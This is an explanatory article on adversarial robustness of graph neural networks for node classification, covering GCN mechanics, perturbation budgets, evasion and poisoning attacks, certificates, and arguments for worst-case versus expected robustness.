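# Adversarial perturbations of graph neural networks: why node classification needs worst-case robustness

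## How a graph neural network labels the nodes of a partly labelled graph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that operates on a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. It computes a representation of each node by combining the node's own data with that of its neighbours. Companies use GNNs to recommend friends and catch fraud, and chemists use them to predict the properties of molecules. One of the most common tasks is node classification, in which the labels of a few nodes are known and the model predicts the rest. Because each prediction depends on neighbouring nodes, an edit in one part of the graph can change a prediction in another. Researchers who study adversarial perturbations look for the edits that do the most damage.

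### The data and the task

Suppose a social media company wants to label every account as genuine or fake. Its moderators have checked a few hundred accounts by hand and don't have time to check the millions that remain. For every account, checked or not, the company knows some simple facts, such as whether it has a profile picture and whether it joined this month. The company also knows which accounts are friends.

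*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), which began the study of attacks on this kind of model, represents such data as an attributed graph $G = (A, X)$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for every node and a column for every feature, with a 1 where the node has the feature and a 0 where it doesn't. With $N$ accounts and $D$ features, $A$ is $N \times N$ and $X$ is $N \times D$.

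The accounts that the moderators checked make up the labelled subset $V_L$ of the set $V$ of all nodes. Each has a label from a fixed list of classes, here "genuine" and "fake". The task is to learn a function that gives every node in $V$ one class. Researchers call this semi-supervised node classification, because training uses the labels of a few nodes together with the features and edges of every node.

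### Message passing

*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) recast several existing neural networks for graphs as versions of one procedure, called message passing. The procedure runs in rounds, one for each layer of the network. Each node's initial state is its own feature vector. In each round, the model computes a "message" to the node from the current state of each of its neighbours. It then combines these messages using an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum or a mean, because a node's neighbours have no natural order. The model computes the node's new state from its old state and the combined message.

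The same trained functions apply at every node, so one model can handle accounts with three friends or three thousand. After the first round, an account's state reflects its friends' features. After the second, it also reflects the features of its friends' friends, which its friends' states picked up in the first round. A classifier then turns the final state into a label.

### The graph convolutional network

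Most of the research on attacks starts from one model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed. In its usual form it has two layers:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. $X$ is the feature matrix, and $W^{(0)}$ is a table of trainable weights that turns each node's $D$ features into a smaller number of hidden values (Kipf and Welling used 16 on their citation networks). Multiplying by $\hat{A}$, read "A-hat", replaces each node's values with a weighted combination of its own values and its neighbours'. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. $W^{(1)}$, a second table of trainable weights, turns the hidden values into one score per class, and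 the second $\hat{A}$ combines each node's scores with its neighbours' in the same way. Softmax converts each node's scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The result $Z$ has a row for every node and a column for every class, and the entry $Z_{vc}$ is the model's probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$.

All of the graph's structure enters through $\hat{A}$. To build it, one first joins every node to itself, so that a node's own features stay in the mix. Write $d_i$ for the number of links that node $i$ then has, counting the link to itself. The weight between two linked nodes $i$ and $j$ is

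$$\hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}$$

and it is zero for nodes without a link. Take an account with two friends, so $d = 3$. If one friend also has two friends, the weight on that link is $1/\sqrt{3 \times 3} = 1/3$. If the other friend has 26 friends, the weight is $1/\sqrt{3 \times 27} = 1/9$. The account's own features get a weight of $1/3$. A popular friend therefore counts for less than an obscure one. (These weights add up to $7/9$, so the common description of the GCN as taking an "average" over neighbours is slightly loose.) It also follows that when an account gains or loses a friend, the weights on all of its other links change as well.

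Training means choosing $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ so that the model does well on the nodes with known labels. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\sum_{v \in V_L} \ln Z_{v, c_v}$$

where $c_v$ is the known label of node $v$. For an account that the moderators marked as fake, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gives "fake" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives only 0.1. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights step by step to bring the sum down. Unlabelled nodes have no term in this sum, but they still affect it, because their features flow through $\hat{A}$ into the predictions for labelled nodes. Very few labels can be enough. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, Kipf and Welling trained with 20 labels in each of seven classes, about 5% of the nodes.

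### Why neighbours help

The reason for mixing neighbours at all is homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. Papers mostly cite papers in their own field. The simplest measure is edge homophily, the share of edges whose two ends have the same label:

$$h = \frac{\text{number of edges joining two nodes of the same class}}{\text{number of all edges}}$$

This number can be misleading when the classes differ in size. If 95% of accounts are genuine and friendships form at random, about 90% of edges will still join two accounts of the same class. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024) therefore discusses an adjusted version that corrects for class sizes, and cautions against equating homophily with ease of classification. A graph whose edges mostly join different classes can also be easy for a GNN, because the GNN can learn that pattern. The plain GCN is less flexible because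 its fixed averaging mixes features across class boundaries on such graphs, which Bahi's survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) lists as one of its weaknesses.

Deleting both copies of $\hat{A}$ from the GCN formula leaves an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own features. Comparing the GCN with this graph-blind baseline shows how much the neighbours contribute. Kipf and Welling ran the comparison on three citation networks. On Cora the baseline labelled 55.1% of test papers correctly and the GCN 81.5%, and on Citeseer the figures were 46.5% and 70.3%. The gap was much smaller on Pubmed, a network of medical papers, at 71.4% against 79.0%, so the value of the edges depends a good deal on the data. The baseline is also useful in work on robustness. Because it doesn't use $A$, no edit to the edges can change its output. If a GNN scores below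 it on an edited graph, ignoring the edges would have been better than using them.

Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied why a GCN outperforms a graph-blind network. With 20 labels per class on Cora, a one-layer graph-blind network reached 53.1% accuracy and a one-layer GCN 70.8%, although the two models differ only in the multiplication by $\hat{A}$. With two layers, the graph-blind network reached 55.9% and the GCN 79.8%. They argue that the multiplication helps because it smooths the features. Nodes in the same cluster have many links to each other, so averaging over neighbours makes their features more alike, which makes the nodes easier to classify.

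The drawback is that the nodes are no longer independent samples. A standard image classifier labels each photograph independently of the others in the test set. In a GCN, a change to one node may affect many others, as Günnemann points out in *Graph Neural Networks*, a handbook chapter on robustness.

### Two layers reach two hops

This influence has a limit, and one can read it off the formula. For a single node $v$, the two-layer GCN computes

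$$Z_v = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{u} \hat{A}_{vu}\; \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{w} \hat{A}_{uw}\, x_w W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

where $x_w$ is the feature vector of node $w$. In the outer sum, $\hat{A}_{vu}$ is zero unless $u$ is $v$ itself or one of its neighbours. In the inner sum, $\hat{A}_{uw}$ is zero unless $w$ is $u$ or a neighbour of $u$. The features of a node therefore reach the prediction for $v$ only if the node lies at most two edges away. This region is the receptive field of $v$, and each further layer would extend it by one hop.

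In a chain of four accounts, Ana – Ben – Cem – Dana, the prediction for Ana uses the features of Ben and Cem but not those of Dana. However, the weight on the link between Ben and Cem depends on how many friends Cem has, so Ana's scores shift a little if Cem unfriends Dana.

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses this limit to cut the matrices down to the rows and columns near the node in question, which leaves far fewer possible edits to check. But two hops can still include many nodes. If every account has 100 friends, and one account's friends are not friends with each other and have no other friends in common, that account has 10,000 others within two hops.

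Adding layers brings in more information, but it mostly did not help on the citation networks. Kipf and Welling tried up to ten layers and got their best results with two or three. Depth can hurt because repeated smoothing makes nodes more alike. Li and colleagues proved that, after enough smoothing steps, all nodes in a connected part of the graph end up with the same features, apart from a factor that depends on their number of links. In their example, a social network of 34 karate club members, an untrained two-layer GCN separated the two groups fairly well, but more layers blurred them together.

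### Transductive and inductive learning

There are two ways to train and test a node classifier, and results from one do not automatically hold for the other. In transductive learning, the test nodes are already in the graph during training and only their labels are missing, as when a company wants to label its existing accounts. In inductive learning, the model labels nodes that were absent during training, such as accounts opened later. *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes inductive methods as producing general rules for unseen nodes, and transductive methods as reasoning from specific training cases to specific test cases.

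The early work on GCNs, including the experiments of Zügner and colleagues, is transductive. GraphSAGE, a well-known inductive method from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017), samples some of each node's neighbours and learns how to combine them. The two settings differ more in how a model is trained and tested than in its formula. The size of a GCN's weight tables does not depend on the number of nodes, so a trained GCN can run on a graph that has grown. Bahi considers the inductive setting the one that matters for deployment, because real systems constantly gain new users.

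The choice between the transductive and inductive settings matters even more for robustness. Suppose someone trains a model on a clean graph, and an attacker edits the graph afterwards. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a trivial defence exists in the transductive setting, which is to store the clean graph during training and ignore any later version. No edit can then lower the model's accuracy, but the model has not learned to resist edits and cannot use the links of a new account. This defence fails in the inductive setting because the test nodes are absent during training. *EvA* (2025), a more recent paper on attacks, also warns that transductive tests give a false sense of robustness, and it reports its own transductive results only in the supplement. The objection applies to edits made after training, since a defender whose graph was edited before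 training has no clean copy to store.

### The benchmark graphs

Three small graphs recur throughout this research. Cora-ML and Citeseer are citation networks. In Cora-ML each feature records whether a certain word occurs in a paper's abstract, and the classes are research areas such as neural networks or learning theory. PolBlogs is a network of American political blogs and the links between them, from around the 2004 election. Zügner and colleagues kept only the largest connected part of each graph, which gave these sizes (the last column follows from the other two):

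| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average links per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 |

They labelled 20% of the nodes, trained on half of those, and used the other half to decide when to stop training. Cora-ML is a different dataset from the Cora that Kipf and Welling used, and their version of Citeseer has 3,327 nodes, so accuracies from different papers are not always comparable even when the dataset names match.

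Deployed graphs are much larger. In *GiGL*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the system behind Snapchat's GNNs, which the company uses to recommend friends and detect spam and abuse, among other things. Its graphs have up to hundreds of millions of nodes and routinely have 10 to 50 billion edges. Even 10 billion is more than a million times the number of edges in Cora-ML. Bahi's survey describes the citation networks as now too small to tell good models from mediocre ones.

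Researchers still use small graphs, and *EvA* reports results on Cora-ML. This is probably in part because attacks on small graphs take less computation. An attacker who wants to add or remove one edge in Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes to choose from, which a computer can search. A graph with 100 million nodes has about 5 quadrillion pairs.

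## What a worst-case perturbation is

The GCN's 81.5% accuracy on Cora was measured on one graph, so it doesn't show what the model would predict if a few citations were missing or false. Worst-case robustness for a node means that the model classifies it correctly on every graph in a set of altered graphs. A single graph on which the model gets the node wrong disproves it.

### Correct on every permitted graph

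Researchers call this collection the perturbation set, written $\Phi(G)$. It could contain, for example, every graph that differs from the original graph $G$ in at most ten edges. It always contains $G$ itself, because an attacker is free to change nothing. A model $f$ is correct in the worst case on a node $v$ with true class $c_v$ if

$$f(\tilde{G}, v) = c_v \quad \text{for every } \tilde{G} \in \Phi(G)$$

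where $f(\tilde{G}, v)$ is the class that the model predicts for $v$ on the altered graph $\tilde{G}$. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, use a weaker condition. They call a model robust on a node if its prediction stays the same on every graph in the set, whether or not that prediction is right. A model that labels every account "genuine" is perfectly robust in this sense and wrong about every fake. Worst-case correctness requires the right prediction on $G$ as well. (It also assumes that the edits leave the node's true class unchanged, which is not always so.)

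A simple model shows how worst-case robustness differs from ordinary accuracy. The model averages an account's score with its friends' scores, then labels the account fake if the average is positive and genuine if it is negative. The target is a fake account that scores 0.5 and has two friends who score 1 each. Its average is $(0.5 + 1 + 1)/3 \approx 0.83$, so the model correctly labels it fake. If the target befriends one account that scores −2, the average falls to $(2.5 - 2)/4 = 0.125$ and the label is still right. If it befriends two such accounts, the average falls to $(2.5 - 4)/5 = -0.3$ and the model labels it genuine. Friends who score 0 would never change the label, however many the target added, because they pull the average towards zero without changing its sign.

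Now suppose the target gains two friends at random from 1,000 strangers, of whom ten score −2 and the rest score 0. The label flips only if both new friends are among the ten, which happens about once in 11,100 draws. Someone who tests the model with random links will almost certainly conclude that it is reliable for this account. But if the perturbation set allows any two new links, the model fails in the worst case, because one bad pair is enough. Accuracy under random noise is an average over altered graphs, while worst-case accuracy depends only on the most damaging one. As long as the noise stays within the perturbation set, worst-case accuracy can't exceed accuracy under random noise.

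Experiments on real graphs show a similar gap. In *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) attacked 250 nodes of Cora by changing each node's own links until the model, a simplified GCN without the ReLU step, misclassified it. Their method, which searches for the smallest successful change, flipped all 250 nodes with 385 edits in total. Random edits took 6,774 and still left about 10% of the nodes correctly classified. The true gap is probably larger, because the 6,774 seems to leave out the edits made to the 26 or so nodes that never flipped. The random attack stopped only after about 1,000 edits on a node, so those nodes alone would exceed that total.

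Worst-case perturbations differ from both outliers and distribution shift. An outlier is a node with unusual data, and it may arise by accident. As Zügner and colleagues note, an attacker creates adversarial examples on purpose and often designs them to go unnoticed. In distribution shift, the model receives a new kind of data, for instance when a social network expands to a country where people have more friends. Accuracy after the shift is still an average over the new population, so it can be high even if a few well-chosen links would flip most of the labels. Conversely, a guarantee that covers ten edits probably wouldn't help with the new country, which changes far more than ten edges.

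### What the perturbation set contains

To use the definition, one must specify exactly which graphs are in the set. Imagining an attacker with limited access to the data helps, although the definition doesn't require one. Günnemann suggests "perturbation" as a more neutral word than "attack", since errors in the data could also produce the worst graph.

The attacker may be able to change edges, features or labels, or add nodes. For example, the owner of a fake account can befriend people, edit the profile, trick a moderator into marking the account as genuine, or open more accounts. Each kind of edit needs its own limits. For edges, Liu and colleagues list the "fragile" pairs of nodes, which an attacker may link or unlink, and hold all other pairs fixed. If the list contains only existing edges, the attacker can only delete edges. For each feature, they set a minimum and a maximum value.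 In a fraud-detection graph built from Amazon data, one feature is username length, which is easy to change. When they let only this feature vary, between 1 and 10, they found successful attacks on 29.1% of the nodes for a GNN that averages over neighbours.

*Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) limits how many nodes the attacker may add and how many edges and features each added node may have. Raising the edge limit did more damage than raising the feature limit, whose effect levelled off once the limit reached one and a half times its starting value.

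Zügner and colleagues also restrict which parts of the graph can be edited. They distinguish the target, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can edit. A feature may change only at an attacker node, and an edge may change only if at least one of its ends is an attacker node. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the target is not an attacker node, as when a fraudster hijacks a few accounts to change the predicted label of an account he doesn't control. The edge rule would still let him connect a hijacked account to the target. Günnemann describes influencer attacks more strictly, as attacks that leave the target untouched.

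The budget $\Delta$ limits the number of edits. Zügner and colleagues write it as

$$\sum_{u<v} |\tilde{A}_{uv} - A_{uv}| + \sum_{u}\sum_{i} |\tilde{X}_{ui} - X_{ui}| \le \Delta$$

where the first sum counts changed edges and the second counts changed features. The condition $u<v$ ensures that each friendship counts once, although it takes up two entries in $A$. The formula gives a new friendship and a new profile picture the same cost. Günnemann objects that costs differ in real applications, where it may be easy to change features and harder to add edges.

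A global budget alone lets the attacker spend every edit on the same node. Many definitions therefore add a local budget $\delta_v$, which limits the changes to the links of each node $v$:

$$\sum_{u} |\tilde{A}_{vu} - A_{vu}| \le \delta_v$$

In the averaging example, a global budget of 2 is enough to flip the target. If the target also has a local budget of 1, it can gain only one new friend, and the attack fails however large the global budget is. Local budgets also make the perturbation set smaller. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) gives the example of a node with a local budget of 2 and five links that an attacker could delete. Because the attacker can delete at most two of them, there are 16 combinations to check instead of 32.

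Even with a small budget, the set can be enormous. In Cora-ML there are roughly 7.8 trillion ways to change exactly two pairs of nodes. The number of edits is only a rough measure of how similar two graphs are. In principle, any measure of distance could define the set, which would then contain all graphs within a certain distance of $G$. But some measures take a lot of computation, which according to Günnemann is why most work relies on budgets.

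### Editing before or after training

The effect of an edit also depends on when the attacker makes it. In an evasion attack, the attacker edits the graph after training, and the model's weights $\theta$ no longer change. Let $L_{\text{atk}}$ be the attacker's objective, for example the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\tilde{G} \in \Phi(G)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde{G})\big) \qquad \text{with } \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(G)\big)$$

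Training on the original graph fixes $\theta^*$, so this is a one-level problem in which the attacker chooses only the graph. With the objective just described, the model is correct in the worst case exactly when the maximum is below zero, ignoring ties. The negative of this objective is the classification margin, and its minimum over the perturbation set is the worst-case margin.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker edits the graph before training:

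$$\max_{\tilde{G} \in \Phi(G)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*(\tilde{G})}(\tilde{G})\big) \qquad \text{with } \theta^*(\tilde{G}) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde{G})\big)$$

*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) gives one formula for both attacks, and the only difference is whether the model is trained on the original graph (evasion) or the altered one (poisoning). This makes poisoning a two-level problem, because every candidate graph produces its own trained model. To try every change of one edge in Cora-ML, an evasion attacker would have to evaluate one model on 3.9 million graphs, while a poisoning attacker would have to train 3.9 million models.

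A claim of robustness to poisoning is therefore about a training procedure, since there is no single set of weights to examine. Edits to labels matter only under poisoning, because a trained GCN predicts from the edges and features alone. Zügner and colleagues consider poisoning the realistic case for transductive learning, where editing the test nodes also edits the training data.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the graph and the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, they may know only the graph and the model's predictions. This knowledge affects whether an attacker can find a harmful edit, but it is not part of the definition of worst-case correctness, because two new links that flip a label do so whether or not anyone knows the weights. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues,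 2021) therefore uses white-box attacks to study how models respond to "worst-case noise". A model that withstands every permitted edit by an attacker with full knowledge also withstands the edits of an attacker who knows less.

### One node or many at once

In a local attack, the attacker wants to change the prediction for one node and can choose a different altered graph for each target. In a global attack, a single altered graph has to lower the accuracy over many nodes. For a set $T$ of test nodes, the two worst-case accuracies are

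$$\text{local: } \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{v \in T} \min_{\tilde{G} \in \Phi(G)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde{G}, v) = c_v\big] \qquad\quad \text{global: } \min_{\tilde{G} \in \Phi(G)} \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{v \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde{G}, v) = c_v\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it isn't. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the minimum, but the results can be far apart. Take 100 copies of the target in the averaging example, each with its own two friends, and a budget of two edits. An attacker who may choose new edits for each target can flip every one of them, so the local accuracy is 0%. With a single altered graph, two edits flip only one target, so the global accuracy is 99%.

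The company would use the local figure to check whether the owner of one fake account could get it past the model, and the global figure to check how much of its labelling one attacker could ruin.

Nodes in real graphs often share neighbours, so an edit aimed at one node can flip others too. *Dynamic Gradient Influencing for Viral Marketing Using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) applies attack methods to a marketing problem, in which a "flipped" node is a person who adopts a product. Its method accounts for these side effects, so a person who needs more edits can be the better target if those edits also flip enough others.

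Global attacks also need a different objective. Many earlier attacks maximised the average cross-entropy over all nodes, but Geisler and colleagues found that this can waste much of the budget on nodes the model already misclassifies. With two classes, for example, lowering the true class's probability from 0.2 to 0.05 adds about 1.39 to the loss but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the prediction was already wrong. Lowering it from 0.55 to 0.45 adds only 0.20 but makes a correct prediction wrong. Geisler and colleagues proposed objectives that favour nodes close to the decision boundary, which could double an attack's strength. A model that loses little accuracy under a global attack may therefore have been tested with a poor objective.

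### The smallest flipping budget

One can also measure the smallest number of edits that makes the model misclassify a given node, rather than fixing the budget in advance. Zhang and colleagues call this minimum "node robustness". They argue that a fixed budget suits few nodes, because an attack with too small a budget fails and one with too large a budget makes needless edits that are easier to notice.

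For the target in the averaging example, the smallest flipping budget is exactly 2, provided that no account in the graph scores below −2. Two links were enough to flip the label, and a single edit never is. The average has the same sign as the sum of the scores, which starts at 2.5. Deleting a friend lowers the sum by 1, and adding one lowers it by at most 2, so after any single edit the sum is still at least 0.5 and the label stays the same.

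If the target instead has 30 friends who score 1 each, the sum starts at 30.5. Adding 15 links to accounts that score −2 lowers it to 0.5, and a sixteenth makes it negative. Deleting a link to a friend lowers the sum by only 1, so the smallest budget that flips the classification is 16.

Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in real graphs, where nodes with more links usually took more edits to flip. Against a standard GCN, their attack needed about 1.3 edits per target on Cora and 7.8 on the more densely linked PolBlogs. But many nodes in Cora and Citeseer flipped after fewer edits than half their number of neighbours. The GCN's confidence was a poor guide to a node's robustness, because the model tended to be overconfident on the nodes that were easiest to flip.

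These counts come from successful attacks, so they are only upper bounds on the smallest flipping budget. Suppose someone attacks the target with 30 friends but can only find accounts that score −1. This attack needs 31 links, which proves that the smallest flipping budget is at most 31, although the true value is 16. If the attacker gives up after 20 links, that doesn't prove the target can withstand 20 links, since a better choice of links would have flipped it. The counts of Zhang and colleagues, which they treat as the robustness of each node, are also upper bounds. On Pubmed, their method needed 364 edits to flip all 250 targets of the simplified GCN, while an earlier attack needed 359, so at least some of their counts were too high.

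A proof gives a lower bound on the smallest budget that flips the label. To get a quick guarantee for the target with 30 friends, an analyst could pessimistically assume that a single edit both removes a friend who scores 1 and adds one who scores −2, lowering the sum by 3. Ten such edits would leave the sum at 0.5, so no ten edits can flip the label and the smallest flipping budget is at least 11. Eleven would bring the sum to −2.5, but that doesn't show that eleven real edits would succeed, because no real edit lowers the sum by that much.

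The attack and the proof together show that the number lies between 11 and 31. A better attack, using accounts that score −2, would lower the upper bound to 16. A more careful proof, in which each edit either adds or removes a friend, would raise the lower bound to 16, showing that the number is exactly 16.

Liu and colleagues use this kind of calculation in a program that checks real GNNs. For a node whose neighbours' values are known only within certain ranges, the program computes the exact lowest and highest average that a given number of edits can produce. In one of their examples, which allows a single edit, the lowest possible average is 0.5, but a cruder method gives −1.67. If the label depended on the sign of this average, only the exact answer would prove that one edit can't change the label.

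Researchers call such a proof a certificate. When Günnemann wrote his chapter, all certificates for GNNs assumed evasion, but newer work such as *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) also covers poisoning. For a given budget, a prediction is provably robust, provably not robust because an attack has succeeded, or unknown because both the attack and the proof have failed. Günnemann stresses that a large share of unknown cases reflects weak attacks and proofs, and does not clearly show how robust the model is.

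## Three arguments for requiring correctness in the worst case

Günnemann gives three reasons to care how a model handles altered graphs that nobody has ever seen, even if it labels 98% of a company's accounts correctly. First, some people want the model to fail. Second, graphs contain errors even when nobody is cheating. Third, a model that changes its answer after a trivial edit has probably not learned what it was supposed to learn. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a similar list for machine learning in general. Each reason can hold without the others. A genetics laboratory, for example, has measurement errors but no fraudsters.

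### The security argument

1. People who gain from wrong predictions control part of the graph.
2. They choose their edits after seeing how the model behaves.
3. Therefore the model's average error does not predict the error they can cause, and the operator needs to know the worst case.

Günnemann's examples of such people are fraudsters who invent connections to fool a credit-scoring system and users who want their fake news to escape detection. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) adds that adversaries are pervasive on the Web and that attacks there are easy to carry out. Both works present these claims as background and don't measure them, and the evidence varies between deployed systems.

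One objection is that few people would bother with such attacks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raise it against research on image classifiers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Someone who wants to make a self-driving car crash can knock over a stop sign, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. That person doesn't need the attack that researchers commonly worry about, which is to alter the sign so subtly that only the car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need undetectable changes and found no compelling case. They accept that spammers and malware authors are real attackers, but these attackers write whatever works rather than limiting themselves to small changes to a random example.

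The objection is weaker for graphs, because adding friends on a social network is ordinary and needs no special skill. The objection still shows that the perturbation set has to match what attackers do. If a spammer can open 500 new accounts, a guarantee about ten edits to existing friendships is of little use to the company.

Attacks also cost money. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an imperfect malware detector can still be useful if the features it relies on are expensive to change. Bojchevski and Günnemann give the attacker a budget because changing an edge is likely to cost him something. Suppose a false friendship costs $1 and a fake account earns its owner $10. Disguising an account that takes 16 new links to misclassify would then lose money, so the company only needs worst-case correctness up to ten edits. Costs shrink the perturbation set, but the attacker will still pick the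 most damaging edits he can afford.

The claim that attackers choose their edits after seeing the model is what separates an attack from noise. As Gilmer and colleagues explain, an attack method that ignores the model produces altered inputs from a fixed distribution. The company can collect examples, train on them, and expect its average error on new examples to be about the same. If the method depends on the model, there is no such distribution, because each retraining changes which edits work. (How much attackers need to know about the model is a question for experiments.)

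The company can also react. Email providers keep updating their spam filters as spammers change their methods, and nobody expects a filter to withstand every possible email. This is reasonable when each mistake does little harm, but it works less well for a bank, which may lose an entire loan the first time an attack succeeds.

### The expected-loss objection

A company could accept all of this and still say that its job is to keep its expected loss low. If attackers are rare, a model that handles ordinary accounts well may be the better choice even if attackers can easily fool it.

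Let $e$ be a model's error on unattacked accounts, $w$ its error on accounts whose owners make the most damaging permitted edits, and $q$ the share of accounts whose owners attack. If all errors cost the same, the expected error is

$$(1-q)\,e + q\,w$$

A fragile model might have $e = 2\%$ and $w = 90\%$, and a robust one $e = 5\%$ and $w = 20\%$. If 1% of owners attack, the fragile model has an expected error of 2.9% and the robust one 5.2%. The robust model has the lower expected error only when more than about 4.1% of owners attack.

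This is a good objection, but it treats $q$ as a constant. If nine out of ten attacks succeed, more people will try. If that raised $q$ to 10%, the fragile model's expected error would be 10.8%. The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally harmful, while attackers seek the errors that benefit them. If a disguised fake account does 20 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the break-even share falls from 4.1% to about 0.2%.

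Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a model with low expected loss may still do arbitrarily badly on a particular input. An average is therefore the wrong measure where a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable.

Even a company that wants to minimise expected loss has to know $w$, since it appears in the formula. The objection therefore supports weighing worst-case error against ordinary accuracy, but not leaving worst-case error unmeasured. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the usual robustness score is already such a compromise, because it averages the worst cases over all inputs.

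### The reliability argument

1. Real graphs contain errors that nobody made on purpose.
2. The people who use a graph don't know which of its edges are wrong.
3. A model that is correct on every graph within a given number of edits is correct whichever errors occurred, provided that there are no more errors than that.
4. Therefore a model whose mistakes matter should be correct in the worst case.

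The standard example is the gene interaction network, in which an edge records that two genes interact. According to Günnemann, constructing these networks often introduces spurious edges, so "nature itself might be the adversary". Bojchevski and Günnemann also call an edge fragile if the analyst isn't certain that it exists. With 20 fragile edges and no limit on how many can change, there are about a million possible graphs, and finding the worst one is the same mathematical problem whether the changes come from errors in the data or a human attacker.

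As in the averaging example, random tests can miss a rare failure. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a deliberate search might find one. Whether the failure matters depends on how often the system runs. A laboratory that classifies 20,000 genes will almost certainly never see it, but a service that makes a billion predictions a day will fail about once daily.

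The guarantee is harder to apply to a gene network than to a social network. The errors are already in the graph when the analyst receives it, and the correct graph is unknown. If the two differ by at most ten edges, the correct graph lies in the perturbation set around the faulty one. A certificate for ten edits then proves that the model would give a gene the same label on both graphs, but not that the label is right. A certificate for evasion also assumes fixed weights, although the model probably learned them from the faulty graph. Finally, the analyst has to justify the assumption that the graphs differ by at most ten edges.

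A more fundamental objection is that naturally occurring spurious edges aren't chosen to do the most damage, and Günnemann himself observes that random changes often have little effect. An analyst who rejects the model in the averaging example because of its worst case gives up a model that gives the wrong answer in only about one of every 11,100 random draws of two links.

Several papers on machine learning in general make the same complaint. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) suggests that a worst-case adversary may be "too strong and unnatural". *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) warns that training against the worst case tends to overcompensate for rare events. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary training as accurate but brittle and worst-case training as robust but conservative.

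### Expected robustness as a rival criterion

If nature picks the errors at random, it seems natural to ask how often a random error changes the prediction. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks Subject to Node Feature Attacks*, turn this question into a criterion. They define the expected vulnerability of a model $f$ as

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\epsilon}[f] = \Pr\Big[\, d\big(f(\tilde{G}),\, f(G)\big) > \sigma \,\Big]$$

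Here $G$ is a graph from the data and $\tilde{G}$ is an altered graph within distance $\epsilon$ of it, where the distance is a weighted sum of the changes to the edges and to the features. The function $d$ measures how much the model's output changes, and $\sigma$ is the largest tolerated change. For node classification, $\sigma$ determines how many predictions must change for an attack to succeed. The model has expected robustness at level $\gamma$ if $\mathrm{Adv}_{\epsilon}[f] \le \gamma$. If one changed prediction is enough for an attack to succeed, $\gamma = 0.01$ means that at most 1% of altered graphs change a prediction.

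Abbahaddou and colleagues estimate this number by drawing altered graphs uniformly from the permitted region and counting the failures. This works for any GNN and requires no attack algorithm. When the edits are to features, the random samples are almost the same size as a deliberate attack and differ from it mainly in direction. In a region with 1,000 dimensions, for instance, only about four in 100,000 uniform samples lie less than 99% of the way from the center to the edge.

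Worst-case robustness implies expected robustness, because if no permitted graph changes the prediction, the share that does is zero. Abbahaddou and colleagues claim the converse as well, that expected robustness at level $\gamma$ gives "worst-case" robustness at the same level. They note in their proof that the worst-case graphs are a subset of the permitted graphs, so a random draw can't be more likely to hit a harmful graph in the subset than in the whole set. That is correct, but it only limits how often random draws do harm, and an attacker doesn't draw at random. In the averaging example, the expected vulnerability to two new links is about 0.00009. The model therefore has expected robustness at $\gamma = 0.0001$, but an attacker who picks the right two links flips the label every time.

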